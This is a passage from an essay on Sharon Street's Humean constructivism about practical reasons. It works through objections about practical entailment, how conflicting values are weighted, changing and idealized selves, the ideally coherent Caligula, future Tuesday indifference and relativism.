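Street still has to exclude the Kantians, and she does so by arguing that a truth about what agents are cannot give an agent a reason. Her own argument moves from a truth about what judging is to a reason to board a plane, but only because the traveller already judges that she has conclusive reason to be in Rome. Given that judgement, the rule about means and ends gives her a reason to board the plane. If she valued nothing, the rule would give her no reason to do anything. Kantians need to derive an agent's first value, as well as the rule, from the nature of agency. They can reply that there are means every agent needs, but they have so far found it difficult to get from these to any concern for other people.

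### Making "follows" exact

According to Greif, Street explicitly did not mean logical entailment when she first set out her theory that reasons follow from a standpoint, but by 2012 she was writing that they follow "as a logical or instrumental matter". The later wording allows two sorts of inference. If Ruth judges that she has reason to keep all her promises, it follows logically that she has reason to keep her promise to Leo, and it follows instrumentally that she has reason to set her alarm. Neither sort of inference would take Ruth from her own interests to anyone else's.

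Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that Street still needs a semantic theory, an account of what sentences about reasons mean. Schwartz and Velasco try to provide one. They begin with Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street claims that Ann has a reason to buy one and that this follows from within Ann's point of view. Schwartz and Velasco think that it can't follow from there. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself and her reasons, and she concludes with a plan, *to buy a calculator*. Somebody else could derive the sentence "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" from a general theory of how reasons depend on values, together with the fact that Ann loves counting grass. But this would be theorizing about Ann, and constructivists have traditionally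 wanted the truth about reasons to come from practical reasoning.

They therefore keep the practical reasoning and change what follows from it. On their account, "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if the plan *to buy a calculator* follows from Ann's attitudes, which include plans and beliefs. A set of attitudes "practically entails" a plan if the person carries it out in every possible world where all her beliefs are true and all the plans in the set succeed. Ann plans to count blades of grass, and believes that she needs a calculator for this and can buy one. In every world where these beliefs are true and she counts the grass, she buys a calculator. So she ought to buy one, whether or not she has drawn that conclusion.

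A person's attitudes usually do not single out one option. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, far to the north, could walk, hitchhike, take the bus or drive. Schwartz and Velasco suggest that she ought to drive if driving best satisfies everything she values, including convenience and safety. They treat "has a reason" as a much weaker claim. A person has a reason to do anything that raises the probability of something she values, so she also has a reason to start walking north.

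R. Jay Wallace has asked where the rule that we must take the means to our ends gets its authority. If it comes from a person's values, it is as contingent as they are. If it is an unexplained truth about how we must reason, at least one truth about reasons was not constructed by anyone. And if it is not a normative rule at all, why should anyone obey it? Schwartz and Velasco accept that it is not normative. They hold that whether Ann buys a calculator in every world of a certain kind is not a normative question, just as it is not a normative question whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If Ann does not buy one, she breaks only the norm that she ought to buy a calculator, not a further norm telling her to obey the rule. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic, that rules of inference are not extra premises, in a story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument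 but keeps demanding another before he will accept the conclusion.

This seems a good answer to Wallace, but it still depends on Schwartz and Velasco's disputed claim that "what Ann ought to do" means what follows from her attitudes. A realist may be wrong to say that Clara ought to help the flood victims even though nothing in her attitudes supports it, but he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself or misusing the word "ought". Schwartz and Velasco acknowledge that they are only trying to state the best version of constructivism, not defending it against realism.

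Schwartz and Velasco's definition of "ought" also departs from Street in using the person's beliefs, including false ones. Suppose the organism that values survival believes that the poisonous plant is the only thing that can keep it alive. In every world where this belief is true and the organism survives, it eats the plant, so on their definition it *ought* to eat the plant. Street needs the opposite result, that eating the plant is a mistake, which is why C2 refers to the means that really are necessary and not to those the person thinks are. Schwartz and Velasco could replace the organism's beliefs with the facts, and their definition of "has a reason", which concerns what makes a valued outcome more probable, already seems to work that way.

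With that change, their account explains what a Humean means when she talks about somebody else's reasons. Expressivists think that judgements about what people ought to do express something more like a desire than a belief, so on their view, when Ruth says that the tormentor ought to stop, she is taking a stand against what he is doing. Schwartz and Velasco think that she is making a claim about what follows from *his* attitudes. If nothing he values favours stopping, her claim is false, however decent her own values are. He could easily have *a* reason to stop, since stopping might help him get home in time for dinner, but that reason would have nothing to do with the stranger.

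## Which mistakes the Humean account can recognize

Street thinks Humeans can often tell people that their values are wrong, even if all that counts against the tormentor's cruelty is that it may make him late for dinner. Her reason is that people get facts or means wrong and hold values that their own deeper values rule out.

Mistakes of fact can affect what a person values as well as what she does about it. Suppose Ruth treasures a ring because she thinks it belonged to her grandmother, when her uncle bought it at a market last year. If nothing else she cares about gives her a reason to treasure it, a Humean can say she is wrong to do so, even if she never finds out. Clara, though, has her facts and her logic right. A Humean can fault her indifference to outsiders only if her own deeper values rule it out, so we need to know what makes one value deeper than another.

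### Beth and the chili

Street needs an answer for C6, which is overridden by whatever a person *more deeply* judges she has reason to do. Her test case is the woman who doesn't know there are peanuts in her chili, whom *Applications in Metaethics* calls Beth. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the chili and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life.

Street holds that the depth of a judgement depends on how strongly a person holds it and how close it is to the centre of her web of judgements. Beth may be ravenous, but her judgement about the chili supports almost nothing else, while her judgement about a long life supports, and is supported by, many of her other judgements about what she has reason to do. So she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili, and she is wrong to think otherwise.

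Beth is an easy case because her concern for her life is both stronger and more central than her appetite. Clara's case is harder because one of her judgements could be stronger while the other is more central.

### Clara's values in numbers

Suppose, artificially, that we could measure how strongly Clara holds her values. Her judgement that anyone's suffering calls for relief has a strength of 5, and her judgement that outsiders don't matter has a strength of 4. She has never connected the first judgement with anything else she values. The second fits well with her loyalty to her people, her pride in the relatives who guarded the border, and her opinions about who should pay for whom. These links add 3 to its strength.

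If we score Clara's values by strength alone, concern beats indifference 5 to 4, so she should have given up her indifference, and keeping it was a coherence error. If we also count the links, indifference wins 7 to 5, and she made no mistake. Her values and the facts about the flood are the same in both cases, and only the scoring differs.

Let *w* be the weight of one point of linkage compared with one point of strength. Indifference then scores 4 + 3*w* and concern scores 5, so indifference wins whenever *w* is greater than one third. Street's rule counts both strength and centrality but doesn't fix *w*, and until something does, we can't say whether Clara is mistaken.

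Even with a fixed *w*, we would have to decide which links belong to which judgement. Suppose Clara also nurses sick neighbours and gives money to the village hospital. If these activities support her judgement that suffering calls for relief, and add 3 to it, then concern wins by 5 + 3*w* to 4 + 3*w*, whatever *w* is. But perhaps they support only the narrower judgement that her *own people's* suffering calls for relief, which she still holds after deliberating, and so add nothing to the broader one. Clara may not know which judgement they support.

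Greif raises a similar problem about conflicts between one strong value and several weaker ones. He imagines a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her religion, her moral condemnation of homosexuality and her fear of rejection. If her orientation has a strength of 5 and the three opposing values have a strength of 2 each, she should give up the opposing values when we compare the strongest value on each side, but not when we add up the strengths on each side. Greif argues that the concept of valuing isn't precise enough to determine which method is right.

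### Whether the priority rule is part of valuing

Street can't settle these questions by asking how a sensible person would weigh things, because her rules have to come from what it is to value something at all. The case of the traveller to Rome gives some reason to think that the rule about means and ends does. Greif argues that there is no such reason in the case of the rule giving priority to stronger values.

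One objection to Street's Humean account uses the example of Joe, a smoker who cares about his long-term health more than he enjoys smoking. Joe reasons from the weaker value and concludes that, since he wants to smoke, he needn't live so long. He may be irrational, but he is still valuing something. If people stopped valuing whenever they put a weaker value first, nobody could underestimate how much something matters to her. Street wants to allow for underestimation, since she thinks a smoker may be making that mistake. So she can't make the rule that stronger values come first part of what valuing is without losing the mistakes the rule was meant to identify.

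A Humean might reply that the rule comes from the question we are asking, not from the nature of valuing. Street says something like this in a footnote quoted in the handout *Applications in Metaethics*. Her rule gives priority to a person's deepest judgements because we are asking about *that person's* reasons, and in an important sense the person is to be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. The handout answers that it takes a substantive intuition to hold that a person's identity determines her reasons. Even if we grant Street that step, strength seems a poor guide to who somebody is. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a family of theories on which only some of a person's desires really speak for her. A man's strongest and most pervasive value might be his standing among his colleagues, although he despises this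 in himself and identifies with his fairly weak love of honesty. On Street's rule, his reasons would still come mainly from his concern for his standing.

The priority rule also fits poorly with Street's definition, which tests each judgement from the standpoint of the person's *other* judgements. If we apply this literally to Clara, her indifference has 3 points of support from her other values and 5 points against it, so it fails. Her concern about suffering has no support from her other values and 4 points against it, so it fails too. To choose between them, we have to count each judgement's own strength in its favour, and *Applications in Metaethics* points out that we should then delete the word "other" from the definition. But then the organism that values only its own survival would seem to be correct to do so, which Street denies. The handout adds that if we weigh judgements against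 each other, it is misleading to say that a person's values *entail* her reasons.

Perhaps each person could supply her own rule. When Street discusses Alex the smoker, she appeals to his judgement about how to trade present pleasure against future health, which we can test against his other judgements. Greif doubts that most people have a general judgement about the order in which to consider their values. If they don't, and no order is correct without one, they have no determinate reasons at all.

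### Conflicts with no answer

Street accepts that there may be no fact of the matter about some conflicts, though she thinks many apparent dilemmas come from not knowing enough. A Humean could develop this into an answer to Greif. A judgement that is both stronger and more central than its rival wins whatever *w* is. Beth's case is like this, so we can say that she is mistaken without choosing a weighting. The verdict varies with *w* only when strength and centrality favor different judgements, and there the Humean can say that the person does not have most reason to choose either option.

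This lets the Humean recognize many ordinary mistakes, and it seems right about some hard choices. Someone torn between two careers may not be missing anything if she can't find the answer. The view is harder to accept in Clara's case, because it implies that there is no fact about whether she was wrong to stop caring about the flood victims.

Accepting indeterminacy has stranger results in a case from Levy's *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* (2019). You judge that you ought to have lunch, and the café has soup and salad. You judge that, all things considered, you ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup. You know that you can't have both, and Levy stipulates that you aren't just dithering. On Street's view nobody can make both judgements in full awareness, so you haven't really made either, and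 neither gives you a reason. The priority rule doesn't help, since you hold both judgements weakly and neither has much to do with the rest of your life. If you have made no other judgement about these dishes, you have no reason to order either. It is natural to say instead that you have *some* reason to order each, and that you exaggerated the strength of both.

Under Street's rule, your judgement that you ought to have lunch doesn't give you these reasons, because the rule covers only *necessary* means. Soup and salad are each sufficient for lunch, but neither is necessary. If we extend the rule to sufficient means, then someone who ought to stop her hunger pangs has a reason to kill herself, since that would certainly stop them. Some philosophers accept this and say the reason is too weak for us ever to mention. Levy thinks a constructivist can't easily accept it. Someone who loves her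 life may judge, as deeply as she judges anything, that she has no reason to kill herself. A trivial judgement about hunger would then override a deep one, which is the reverse of Street's priority rule.

One could add an exception for means that the person judges she has no reason to take. Levy objects that the exception should then also cover necessary means. A traveller who doesn't realize that only a plane will get her to Rome, and sees no reason to board one, could lose her reason to go there because of her ignorance.

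Other Humeans seem better able than Street to recognize mistakes. On Schwartz and Velasco's account, a person has a reason to do anything that makes something she values more probable, so you have a reason to order the soup and a reason to order the salad. You would also have a slight reason to kill yourself when hungry, whether or not you think you do. Because they base reasons on what people plan and value, they don't have to treat your opinion that you have no such reason as another value that has to be overridden.

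There may never have been a customer like the one in Levy's café example, but Levy thinks the case still matters because Street herself says that a theory of value must hold up in hypothetical cases. He also rejects the reply that you have no reason to order either dish if you don't care that they are tasty and cheap. He argues that you are confused and so need guidance, and that it is hard to believe you have conclusive reason to eat lunch but no reason to eat anything on the menu.

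### Getting a value wrong and changing it

The objections so far concern how to tell which of a person's values should take priority. Greif raises another objection that would apply even if we knew. Suppose Alex's concern for his health and his plans for his seventies outweigh the pleasure of smoking, so that he has decisive reason to give up. Alex understands this perfectly, says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette, intending never to stop. He might be underestimating how much his health matters to him. Or he might now care less about it, in which case he is smoking in accordance with his values.

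Greif finds nothing in Street's theory that distinguishes these descriptions. He assumes that a person is normally the authority on what she values, and that otherwise we have to go by her behaviour. Both assumptions suggest that Alex has changed his values. Greif concludes that if every apparent misjudgement could be a change of values, Humeans aren't entitled to say that anyone ever misjudges the importance of her own values. They can still recognize mistakes about facts.

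This seems too quick, because there can be a fact about whether Alex still cares about his health as much as before even if nobody can establish it by watching him light a cigarette. His other behavior is also evidence. If he hides his cough from his doctor, is relieved when the shop is shut and keeps making plans that need healthy lungs, he probably still cares as much as before. He probably doesn't if he cancels those plans without regret. Street includes unconscious judgements in a person's standpoint, so she needn't treat what he says he values as decisive.

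Greif's objection is more troubling when applied to deliberation under ideal conditions. Alex's cough and his evasions are evidence of a lapse, and an ideal deliberator has no lapses. Suppose that strength alone decides which of two conflicting judgements Clara should keep, and that she starts with a concern for everyone's suffering at 5 and indifference to outsiders at 4. As she reflects on the conflict, she thinks about her people's history and what they owe each other, and her concern for everyone's suffering sinks to 1. She keeps the indifference, which is the wrong judgement by the values she started with but the right one by the values she has now. She hasn't overlooked anything, and the only remaining question is which set of values we should judge her by.

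### Earlier and later selves

Shemmer uses "currentists" for people who think that only a person's present desires give her reasons that don't derive from other reasons, and he counts Street among them. His example is a young hiker who leaps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he will be in terrible pain and will curse his younger self for the rest of his life. But he doesn't care about that now, so for a currentist he has no reason to be careful unless something else he values now gives him one.

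On this view neither the earlier Clara nor the later one has general authority. The earlier Clara had conclusive reason to help the flood victims, and the later Clara has none. Such a change can set a person against herself, as with Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one way of understanding him, on which his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for Tuesday. Street comments that the man's earlier and later stages would effectively be at war. The Humean can say what each stage has reason to do, but can't offer a reason for either to give way.

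We could try counting the reasons a person will have later. David Sobel, who also thinks that reasons come from desires, has proposed that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence of this is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves a person's concerns, but he still has to show that her future concerns should count now. The fact that the future person is still you doesn't show this, since your birthday in ten years is also yours and you don't celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich, and asks whether he must start working towards that now. If Sobel is right and Clara can foresee that she will stop caring about outsiders, she may already have a reason to save her money for the things she will care about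 instead.

A person's earlier values don't have more authority than their later ones. Suppose that two years ago you wanted to dig a ditch to protect your house from floods, and a hurricane has since destroyed the house. You have no reason to dig the ditch now. Also, if your earlier values always took priority, you could learn nothing from reflection except how to pursue them better.

But if each standpoint judges only for its own time, people can't criticize their pasts in the way they want to. Greif imagines a man who once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. He was never misinformed about the people he hated. If he was suppressing deeper values of equality and kindness at the time, a Humean can say he had conclusive reason not to join. But if he was a racist at heart, he had no such reason, and Greif concludes that he can't now be right to regret joining.

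Humeans could deny the last step. The man feels regret now, so whether he has reason to feel it depends on his present values, and these give him every reason to regret what he did, to apologize and to make amends. Greif considers a different reply, that the regret is a way of displaying the man's present values, and objects that regret seems to be about the past. It can be about the past on the view I have just described, since the man has reason to regret the past deed. But Humeans can't say that his younger self was mistaken about how to live, and for many people who have changed their lives, regret is mostly the thought that they were mistaken in this way.

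Greif thinks the same problem prevents us from setting long-term goals for who we want to be, because we can't correctly judge a future self with very different values. This is less convincing, because we decide now whether to become that person. If Ruth wants to be more patient in ten years' time, she can judge that goal by her present values.

Shemmer looks for a position between the currentists and Sobel. He agrees with the currentists that all reasons come from present desires, but notes that people differ in how much weight they give their futures, and that we don't usually think this irrational. Sometimes a person adopts a policy of treating certain future considerations as reasons, partly because people often fail to recognize what they really care about at the moment. Shemmer thinks such a policy can have something like the status of a constitution, so that passing desires of a certain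 kind can't count as grounds for breaking it, or even for repealing it when the person reconsiders.

The Humean can also recognize a mistake when someone deliberating abandons her own policy for reasons it was meant to exclude. If Clara had adopted a policy of never letting tribal feeling stop her from pitying someone, she could go wrong by dropping it midway through her reflections because of tribal feeling. But only people who have such a policy can make this mistake, and Clara could instead adopt one that protects her loyalty to her people against pity.

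### Ideal selves who disagree

The problem can arise without any change over time, because a person may have several possible ideal selves at once. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, discusses the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because she would have the right attitudes to it after some process of idealization. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If Ruth is a potential reader, an ideal Ruth who had read it would see no reason to help Leo move unless she gained something by it, while an ideal Ruth who hadn't would go and help him. The first would think the book had opened her eyes, and the second would think it a kind of brainwashing.

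Realists can at least say that one of these Ruths is right about Leo. On the view Carlsmith discusses, there is no independent truth for the idealization to track, so we need another way to choose between procedures. The procedure that gives Ruth the most information would help her avoid mistakes about means, but Carlsmith points out that people usually want idealization to correct more than that. In one of his examples, a man knows that the $10,000 he is about to spend on a grand piano would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. He would give the money away if he imagined those lives more vividly. He isn't missing any fact, so full information alone won't show that he is making a mistake.

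Full information may also produce someone Ruth wouldn't recognize. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with intricate machinery whose value he can't explain to anyone with an ordinary mind. The actual Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and his counterpart tells him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. It is hard to know whether the counterpart sees something valuable that Carlsmith can't, or has just come to have alien values.

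We could instead let Ruth's actual attitudes choose the procedure. Carlsmith worries that this gives her opinions about *how* to deliberate too much authority over everything else she cares about. We can't let her ideal self choose it either, because we would first have to know which ideal self to ask.

Street avoids part of this difficulty, since she doesn't define reasons by what an ideal self would conclude. If Ruth's own values clearly support helping Leo, the egoistic Ruth is just someone a novel has changed. But when a person's values conflict, and strength favours one side and centrality the other, two ideal selves could resolve the conflict differently, each by a scoring that Street's rule allows. One ideal Clara, with a *w* of zero, sends blankets across the border, while another, with a *w* of one, doesn't.

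Carlsmith concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become. At some point she has to decide how far to trust each of her possible selves, and that decision partly makes her who she is. Clara could decide to listen to the version of herself who sends the blankets. If she listens to the other version, a Humean can call this a mistake only if her present values count against it, and with the numbers we gave those values, they don't settle which version she should listen to.

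## The ideally coherent Caligula and the objection from monstrous values

Clara has at least one value that counts against her indifference to outsiders, so a Humean has some chance of showing that she is mistaken. Allan Gibbard imagined a man with no such value. Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula," named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, including how his victims feel, and he never makes an error in logic or in choosing his means.

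Philosophers disagree about where the example first appeared. Greif cites page 145 of Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), which discusses Korsgaard's lectures. Bagnoli's *Authority as a Contingency Plan* (2019) credits Gibbard's 1990 book but gives no page, so the 1999 paper is the safer reference.

Some versions of the case are harder for Humeans than others. Guardo describes a Caligula who tortures people for fun. A Humean might fault him on his own terms, since he may be overlooking something he would enjoy more. A Caligula who just wants people to suffer would carry on even if it bored him. He can still make mistakes about his reasons, but these mistakes don't show that his cruelty is wrong. If he frees a prisoner because he wrongly believes that the prisoner's family will treat him even worse, then on Street's account he had reason to keep the prisoner and was mistaken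 to let him go.

According to the objection from monstrous values, Caligula has conclusive reason not to torture anyone, whatever he wants. If Humean constructivism were true, he would have conclusive reason to torture people. Humean constructivism is therefore false. Street accepts the second premise, so she has to reject the first.

On Street's view, Caligula's aim of making people suffer is neither correct nor incorrect, like that of the organism that values only its own survival, so she doesn't have to say he is right to have it. But this will not satisfy many critics, because on her view Caligula still has reason to do whatever serves the aim.

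### Whether there could be such a man

Realists and Kantians agree that Caligula is mistaken, but Kantians have to find the mistake without appealing to values that exist independently of practical reasoning. In one of two attempts the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, Korsgaard argues that Caligula is mistaken by his own standards, because valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity. He might never realize this if he reflected badly or didn't know some fact.

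Any real Caligula could just have failed to notice his commitment. But the imaginary one reflects perfectly and knows all the facts, so Korsgaard has to say that nobody could fit the description. Her argument seemed weakest, though, against someone who makes no demands on other people, and Caligula could be like that.

Stephen Engstrom, another Kantian, allows that we can think of a coherent Caligula without contradiction. But he argues that there are still no reasons to inflict maximal suffering, given general facts about moral sensibility, people's dependence on one another, and their need to coordinate. Facts like these would restrain an emperor, who needs cooks, guards, and allies who believe his promises. They would do less to restrain an invulnerable Caligula who could feed and protect himself. Even the emperor might have reason to spare only the people he needs, and only for as long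 as he needs them.

### Alien or confused

Street's 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses people like Caligula, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". She thinks that when we judge them confused, we haven't fully imagined them. We picture a human tyrant who fears his rivals, wants his family to admire him, and would probably find something to regret if he thought about his life. On a Humean view, most tyrants like that are mistaken. Street thinks that if we take away everything in the tyrant that might count against the cruelty, he looks alien to us, and we are no longer confident that he has overlooked something.

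This seems partly right. Nobody thinks a shark is mistaken about its reasons when it attacks a swimmer. But Caligula, unlike a shark, can understand a request to stop and explain why he refuses. The more clearly we imagine that he knows what he is doing, the less he resembles a shark. A realist can accept that Caligula is very strange and still think his victims' pain gives him a reason to stop that he cannot appreciate.

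Street can add that we may condemn and resist Caligula from our own standpoint even if he has no reason to stop. Ruth's reasons depend on what she values, and Caligula threatens much of it. She therefore has reason to hide his victims and to help anyone trying to lock him up. She can also truthfully call him cruel.

A Humean loses a certain kind of criticism. When we blame someone, we usually think he could have seen that he shouldn't have done what he did, so we argue with him and expect him to feel guilty. If Caligula had no reason to act differently, he could not have seen that he should. Ruth can hate and fight him, but it is harder to make sense of her blaming him.

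Another of Street's replies separates moral reasons from reasons overall. A reader called Angra Mainyu, commenting on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), summarizes it as advice to set aside our linguistic intuitions about strictly moral reasons, since these may differ from a person's overall normative reasons. When we insist that Caligula has no reason to torture people, we may only mean that he has no *moral* reason to, which could be true even if he has most reason, overall, to do it.

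Angra Mainyu is unsure whether constructivists can stop there, since it seems Caligula would not be morally good whatever attitudes anyone had. If so, moral truths don't depend on attitudes. But Street argued in 2006 that no truths about value are independent of our attitudes, so she would have to say that moral truths are not truths about value. Morality would then be a standard that Caligula really fails to meet but that gives him no reason to do anything. Angra Mainyu adds that this may not be a problem. The position isn't absurd, but it is odd for a theory that was supposed to explain why value matters to us.

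The position also conflicts with the assumption that all claims about right and wrong are claims about reasons. Greif relies on that assumption to conclude that, for Street, an ideally coherent Caligula's conduct would be *right*. A Humean could avoid this by treating "Caligula acts wrongly" as a claim about the speaker's reasons, for example her reasons to condemn and prevent what he does. Ruth's claim would then be true, but she would not be telling Caligula anything about what he ought to do, which was probably her aim.

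Philosophers still debate the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of it cites Justin Morton's *A Dilemma for Streetian Constructivism* (2018) and Michael Gill's *Humean Constructivism and the Authoritative Ought* (2025).

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Street's advice to imagine eccentrics in full detail is easier to assess with Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He cares about his other pains in the ordinary way, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, even if it conflicted with nothing else the man wanted. Walden explains that a Humean has no ground for saying you have a reason to avoid pain on a future Tuesday, or to ease other people's suffering, if nothing in your outlook counts against it.

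Besides the man whose preferences change at midnight, Street imagines one called Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain before, during and after it. Because of a peculiar evolutionary history, his mind goes through a regular cycle, and he feels detached from pain in periods that coincide with Tuesdays. He is like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. Indy doesn't seem irrational, because he doesn't suffer from his Tuesday pains as we would.

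Richard Chappell argues in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Street has changed the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So his indifference doesn't depend on what day he thinks it is. He may just have the ordinary preference for having pains when they will bother him least. To test whether it is rational to care about the day itself, we need a man whose experience of pain is the same all week but who discounts Tuesday pain because it falls on a Tuesday.

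Chappell suggests offering Indy a choice. He can wait until Tuesday and be connected to a machine that gives him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or he can wait until Wednesday and have the machine make him suffer moderately. Someone who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has to take the first option. If Indy takes the second, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he takes the first, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

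Street could accept that it seems irrational and say that our sense of what is irrational comes from dealing with people unlike this man. But a Humean might also be able to agree with Chappell. While the man is in the machine, he feels his pain as something that calls for relief, as anyone would. Street includes such unreflective feelings among a person's evaluative attitudes, so part of the man's own standpoint counts against his policy about Tuesdays. If the policy is shallower than the feeling, he makes a coherence error by choosing the machine. If the policy is deeper, the Humean has to say that, because it is Tuesday, a man begging for his agony to end has no reason to want it to end.

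The comparison with Indy raises a problem for Street's claim that a fully imagined Caligula would not seem mistaken. Indy stopped seeming irrational because the extra detail showed that he wasn't really suffering. More detail about Caligula won't have the same effect, because his victims suffer as we do. Street needs only the weaker claim that Caligula isn't wrong about *his reasons*, and a person can cause terrible suffering without being wrong about anything. But most readers will still feel that he ought to stop, and Street has to persuade them to set that feeling aside. She can appeal to her arguments against realists and Kantians. If those arguments are sound, no account of reasons is left on which the feeling could be correct.

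### Contingent values and love

Humean constructivism also affects how people who hate cruelty might see their own values. Street writes that if a person had entered the world with radically different values, her reasons would have been radically different too. Ruth might then wonder how she can take her opposition to Caligula so seriously, since with different starting values she would have had reason to help him.

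Street answers by comparing moral commitments with love, which is contingent but compelling. Suppose Ruth is helping Leo move on Saturday, and they met only because they once rented rooms in the same house. If she had rented a room elsewhere, she would probably be helping somebody else. She can know this and be just as fond of Leo. Street thinks a moral commitment likewise loses none of its force when we learn that we might not have had it.

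According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Bratman (2012) disputes this by distinguishing love's driving force from its normative authority. If Leo were on trial, Ruth's affection might drive her to lie for him, but we could still ask whether it gave her a good reason to. Grudges and addictions can be just as hard to resist. So Street's comparison may show that Ruth would go on caring about Caligula's victims if she became a Humean, but not that she would be right to.

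A Humean can reply that she never equated authority with force. For Street, an attitude gives a person reasons if it withstands scrutiny from the rest of what she values. Ruth's friendship with Leo probably does, whereas an addict's craving often doesn't. This answers Bratman in Ruth's case, but it also means that Ruth's reasons and Caligula's both get their authority from what each of them values, and only the values differ.

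The comparison between love and moral conviction is limited. Ruth doesn't think strangers who are indifferent to Leo are making a mistake, but she does think people who are indifferent to torture are. Bagnoli, who defends a Kantian view, argues that Street's formal kind of Humean constructivism cannot make sense of ethical judgements that claim universal authority. If Ruth came to regard her horror of torture as she regards her friendship, she might feel it as strongly as ever, but she would have given up her belief that people indifferent to torture are mistaken.

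### When ideal deliberators disagree

Two people might deliberate under ideal conditions and reach opposite conclusions. If practical reason settles the question, as Kantians think it does for cruelty and deceit, at least one of them has made a mistake. If it doesn't, as with the choice between a career in art and one in accountancy, both may be right. A Humean thinks that both may be right on any question, each relative to her own values.

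The words "each for herself" make a difference. Suppose Clara's deepest values include indifference to outsiders, and Ruth's include concern for anyone who suffers. If Clara concludes that *she* has no reason to help the flood victims, and Ruth concludes that *she* does, their conclusions are compatible. But Clara thinks outsiders don't matter, so she would probably say that nobody has any reason to help them. On Street's view that is false, because Ruth has a reason. Ruth is equally mistaken if she thinks Clara has one.

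So on the Humean account, even an ideal deliberator can make mistakes about other people's reasons. Clara and Ruth may know everything about each other's values and still make this mistake if they don't accept that a person's reasons depend on her own values. Such mistakes are fairly common, since most people who condemn cruelty think everyone has reason to avoid it.

Street relies here on the standpoint of the person whose reasons are in question. Greif contrasts this with *speaker relativism*, on which the speaker's standpoint settles whether the claim is true. Suppose Ruth says that Caligula has a reason to stop, and one of his guards says that he doesn't. For a speaker relativist, both can be right, because each claim answers to the speaker's values. Street wants to allow that they really disagree, so she holds that both claims are about what follows from Caligula's values, which means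 that Ruth is wrong and the guard is right.

Greif thinks Street's view is nonetheless a kind of individual relativism, because it contains no reasons that everyone necessarily shares. He says that on this view it would make no sense to ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong as though there were one answer for everybody. He concludes that constructivism has the same advantages and disadvantages as other forms of relativism and is not a new position in metaethics.

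The label seems fair, and Street herself says that her position implies a sort of relativism that isn't alarming. But Greif's complaint about novelty doesn't count against the truth of Street's view. Her view lets us say that Ruth has a reason to help Leo when she has forgotten the loan, unlike the crudest kind of relativism, on which whatever a person thinks right is right for her. A Humean can also make sense of the question about torturing children by asking it of each person in turn. Nearly everyone will have conclusive reason not to do it, though a Humean cannot promise that everyone will.

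Barros accepts the relativism and defends what it implies about Caligula. He thinks Humean constructivists can handle the case well, especially if they adopt *non-indexical contextualism*. On this view, when Ruth says "Cruelty is bad" and Caligula denies it, they are talking about the same claim, but whether it is true depends on whose values we use to assess it. This differs from "I am hungry", which makes a different claim when each of them says it, because "I" refers to a different person. So Ruth and Caligula contradict each other about cruelty, and nobody could agree with both, even though what each says is true by his or her own standard.

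This explains better than Street's definition why an argument between Ruth and Caligula would feel like a real disagreement. But it would not help Ruth show, in terms Caligula should accept, that he is the one who is wrong. Barros suspects that people want a clear answer about what they ought to do more than they want one answer for everybody. He grants that this is an empirical matter and finds that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes his suspicion.

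Constructivists could also make reasons relative to a larger group. exapologist suggests that natural selection shapes the basic value judgements of a species, which give its members categorical reasons. A human Caligula might have reason to stop because he is human, while an alien that hunted people for sport might have none. This fits Street's observation that coherent eccentrics look alien. But if Caligula doesn't share the judgements typical of his species, it is hard to see why they should determine his reasons. Street's own theory can't explain this, since it makes his reasons depend on *his* judgements.

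### Whether constructivism is true for everyone

Guardo examines an argument that Humean constructivism is trivial because its relativism about reasons applies to the theory itself. If constructivism is true, a judgement about practical reasons is true only relative to somebody's standpoint. Constructivism is itself such a judgement, so it too is true only relative to a standpoint. A realist can then say that constructivism is false relative to her standpoint, and need not worry that it is true relative to Street's.

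Street answers that constructivism follows from every standpoint, a claim Guardo calls the "Kantian basis thesis". She means that her evolutionary argument against realism is sound from within every standpoint.

Guardo denies that it is. The argument assumes that a realist who thinks selection had nothing to do with independent truths about value should conclude that most of our value judgements are probably off track. To reject the alternative, that selection favoured ancestors who could detect these truths, Street also assumes that we should choose between scientific hypotheses by comparing virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power. Both premises concern *epistemic* reasons, which are reasons for a belief that count in favour of its truth. Street is also a constructivist about epistemic reasons, so on her view which ones a person has depends on what that person values.

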